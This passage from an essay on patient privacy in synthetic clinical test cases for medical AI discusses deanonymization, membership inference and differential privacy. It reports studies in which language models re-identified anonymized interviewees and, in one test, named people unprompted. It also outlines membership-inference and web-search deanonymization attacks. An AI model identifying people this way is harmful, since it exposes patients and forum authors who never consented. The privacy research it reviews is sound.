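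Newer models can also search the web, and researchers have tested whether they can identify people from text other than clinical notes. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, took 24 anonymized interviews with scientists about their use of AI and linked six to particular published works, using ordinary commercial tools. In a controlled test in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026), Claude 4.5 named the right person in 16 of 20 cases even though the task did not call for identifying anyone, and GPT-5 did so in 19 of 20 when asked.

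Scientists are easier to identify than most patients because they publish descriptions of their work, but some patients have public information about them too. A person with a rare disease may have appeared in a local newspaper, run a fundraising page or written about the illness online, and a model could match any of these to a detailed test case.

### Cases with no patient behind them

Apartsin and Aperstein give privacy as the main reason for generating clinical text, but the argument holds only if the cases are not based on real patients. If an invented 34-year-old happens to resemble a real woman, the case reveals nothing about that woman, because none of its facts came from her. But a clinician who writes up last week's patient under another name is still describing a real patient. A general-purpose language model could also reproduce a real patient's details if asked for a case of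 a disease that appears in only three published reports.

Synthetic cases can also lack realism when people write them. For *GerMedIQ*, Hofenbitzer, Schöning and colleagues (2025) wanted German patients' answers to the questions doctors ask when taking a history. Privacy rules prevented them from collecting real answers, so they paid 39 people without medical training to answer 116 questions as if they were patients. Anyone can download the resulting 4,524 answers. But the participants had no known medical history, and the researchers had asked them for grammatical, reasonable answers, so the set probably leaves out much of the confusion in real interviews.

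The volunteers' answers were still shorter than those of language models, averaging about six words or word pieces on yes-or-no questions, compared with 11 for medium-sized general models. Human raters nevertheless preferred the largest Mistral model's answers to the volunteers'.

### Membership inference

Synthetic cases can still expose patients if the generator was trained on hospital records, because a model can reproduce its training notes, as Me-LLaMA did with MIMIC. Even if it copies nothing word for word, its output may reveal whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Trying to find this out is called membership inference. Membership alone can be sensitive. If all the training records came from an HIV clinic, it reveals that the person was a patient there.

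In *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text*, Sun, Schlegel and colleagues (2026) measured how often such attacks succeed. They repeatedly trained a small generator on private texts, including a chosen target record in about half of the runs, and had it write a synthetic set after each run. The attacker had a copy of the target record and compared it with the synthetic set, for example by counting shared phrases, to judge whether the generator had trained on it. The researchers deliberately chose unusual records as targets. The table shows the attacks' best results when the generator had no special protection.

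| Training texts | Target records | AUC | Members caught with at most 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital discharge summaries | Unusual text | 0.64 | 14% |
| Hospital discharge summaries | Eight or more of the listed illnesses | 0.77 | 28% |
| Posts about drug side effects | Unusual text | 0.80 | 53% |
| Posts about drug side effects | Rare combinations of labels | 0.86 | 59% |

The patients with many illnesses, whom a stress test should include, were easier to detect than those whose summaries merely read unusually.

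How much an attacker learns from a 28 percent detection rate depends on what share of the candidates were in the training data. If an attacker has summaries for 1,000 such patients and 50 of them were in the training data, the attack would correctly flag 14 of the 50 but also wrongly flag about 48 of the other 950. Fewer than a quarter of the flagged patients would have been in the training data. If half of the 1,000 had been in the training data, about 85 percent of the flags would be right.

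Membership inference requires an attacker to already have the patient's summary, which contains most of what there is to hide. For test cases, the likeliest harm is that a generated case repeats recognizable details about someone. Membership inference is therefore more useful as a warning that a generator stays too close to its sources than as a way of showing this harm.

Rewriting real notes with a general model offers little protection by this measure. Sarkar and colleagues extracted up to 1,000 key phrases from each of 4,033 MIMIC summaries and had GPT-3.5 write a new note around them, so the result was closer to a paraphrase than to an invented case. They then trained a diagnosis-coding program on either the real or the rewritten notes and attacked it. The attack's AUC was 0.75 with the real notes and between 0.71 and 0.74 with the rewritten ones. These figures are not comparable with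 those in the table, because the attacker had very favourable conditions and used the coding program's probabilities.

Other generators leak less. *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) tested three of them on structured records rather than free text. Membership inference attacks did no better than chance against synthetic versions of MIMIC records, but reached an AUC of 0.60 against one generator on another dataset.

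### Differential privacy and its cost

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any single record can affect what a program releases. Take two datasets, *x* and *x′*, that differ by one record. A program *M* is differentially private if, for every set of possible outputs *S*,

Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε · Pr[*M*(*x′*) ∈ *S*] + δ

Here δ is a very small allowance for failure, and ε, the privacy budget, controls how far the two probabilities can differ. Including a record can make an output at most about 2.7 times as likely at ε = 1, and about 3,000 times as likely at ε = 8. Developers usually meet the limit by capping each record's influence on the model during training and adding random noise. If δ is negligible, an attacker who wrongly flags 5 percent of the records not used in training can correctly identify at most 14 percent of those that were used at ε = 1, but up to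 98 percent at ε = 4.

Real attacks do much worse than the guarantee allows. At ε = 1, the AUCs in the table fell to between 0.58 and 0.61. Such scores may be mostly luck, although Sun and colleagues interpret them as remaining leakage. Each score is based on about 50 runs with the target and 50 without, so chance can easily move it by 0.05. The researchers also reported the best of 32 ways of comparing the texts. This objection hardly affects the scores of 0.77 and above.

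Wu and colleagues tested for copying more directly. They planted five invented identities, with names and addresses, in the training notes and repeated each one 100 times. The generator reproduced three of them without differential privacy and none with it at ε = 8. None out of five is weak evidence by itself, but the planted text also fell from first to 3,425th when ranked by likelihood against 10,000 alternatives.

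Differential privacy makes synthetic text less realistic. *SynBench* (Sun, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025) compared generators using MAUVE, which scores how closely two collections of text resemble each other, from 0 to 1. Two sets of real discharge summaries scored 0.99. Synthetic summaries scored 0.42 when the generator was trained without differential privacy. With it, they scored 0.02 at every privacy budget from 4 down to 0.5.

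The loss also affects what other models can learn from the notes. In one of *SynBench*'s tests, a model trained on real MIMIC notes scored 76.3 out of 100 at assigning broad categories of diagnosis. It scored 70.7 when trained on synthetic notes generated without privacy protection, and 63.5 when trained on notes generated at ε = 4. Always guessing the most common answer would have scored 52.5.

Better methods recover some of the loss. Wu and colleagues' system, Term2Note, writes each section of a note from a list of clinical terms. Its MAUVE score was 0.46 without differential privacy and 0.31 at ε = 2, where a standard method scored 0.01. Its notes still contained mistakes that could invalidate a test item, such as calling the stomach drug omeprazole an antibiotic.

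For rare cases, I doubt that better engineering can remove the conflict. If only one patient in the records has a certain unusual presentation, differential privacy requires the generator's output to be nearly the same whether or not she is included. The generator therefore can't reliably learn the presentation from her, even though hers is the kind of case a tester would want from real data. Differential privacy suits common illnesses better, because many patients share the pattern.

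The privacy guarantee also has gaps. Term2Note's guarantee applies to each note rather than each patient, so a patient with ten notes has weaker protection. No such guarantee covers text used to train the generator before the private training began. *SynBench* found that roughly 9.5 percent of the posts about drug side effects, which researchers can get only by signing an agreement, were already in a public collection of web text.

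### Testing inside the hospital

HIPAA lets a hospital use its own records to assess the quality of its care, and the hospital can hire an outside company under a contract that protects the data. It can also avoid sharing cases by running an open-weight model on its own computers. But the strongest models are mostly hosted services, and *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* says that data agreements and hospital policies often forbid sending patient notes to them. A hospital without a suitable contract may therefore be unable to test the model it most wants to use.

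As a compromise, the systems in *PrivMeSA* use a local model that reads the whole record but sends outside models only part of the information when asking for advice. Facts that are harmless in separate messages can identify someone when combined. To check how much the messages reveal, another language model collects the patient's details from all of them, including age, vital signs and main complaint, and counts the matching patients among 205,504 in MIMIC's emergency records. In a test, though, withholding details changes the case the outside model sees, so a wrong answer may reflect what the local model left out.

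The hospital can then publish the scores and keep the cases private. An overall accuracy figure for thousands of patients reveals practically nothing about any one of them. Results for small groups reveal more, and stress tests are often run to get those results. For example, Medicare's rule would prohibit publishing a separate result for the seven patients with bleeding around the brain in Bao's test, though the rule doesn't apply to MIMIC.

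Outsiders also have to trust the hospital's reference answers, as they do with NOHARM's private cases. Several hospitals could run the same test on their own patients and publish combined results, which would make the groups larger and show whether a finding holds outside one city. Outsiders still could not read the cases that a model got wrong.

### Posts that anyone can read

Medical forums, such as those that Kopka and colleagues and LiveMedBench used, let researchers collect patients' own words without an application or a contract. HIPAA covers health care providers, insurers and the companies that work for them, so it generally doesn't apply to what people post about themselves. European law is stricter. It relaxes the special ban on using health data if the person has clearly made the data public, but researchers still need a legal basis for using the data.

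Neither rule means that the people who wrote the posts agreed to their use as test cases. Someone who asks strangers about a rash wants an answer and may delete the post a week later, but a benchmark may already have a permanent copy.

Removing the username from a forum post does little to hide its author, because anyone can paste a sentence into a search engine and find the original. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) tests a more capable attack, in which a model receives a description drawn from someone's posts and searches the web for the person's real name. Paraphrasing the posts would defeat the simple search but might not defeat this attack, and it would discard the original wording, which is the main reason to use forum posts.

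Researchers could instead ask for permission, either by contacting the people who wrote the messages or by inviting people to donate messages they have already sent to a doctor or chatbot. Those who agree may not be representative, and people with embarrassing or frightening symptoms seem especially likely to refuse. The resulting set would then contain too few of their cases, and testers might have to invent some.
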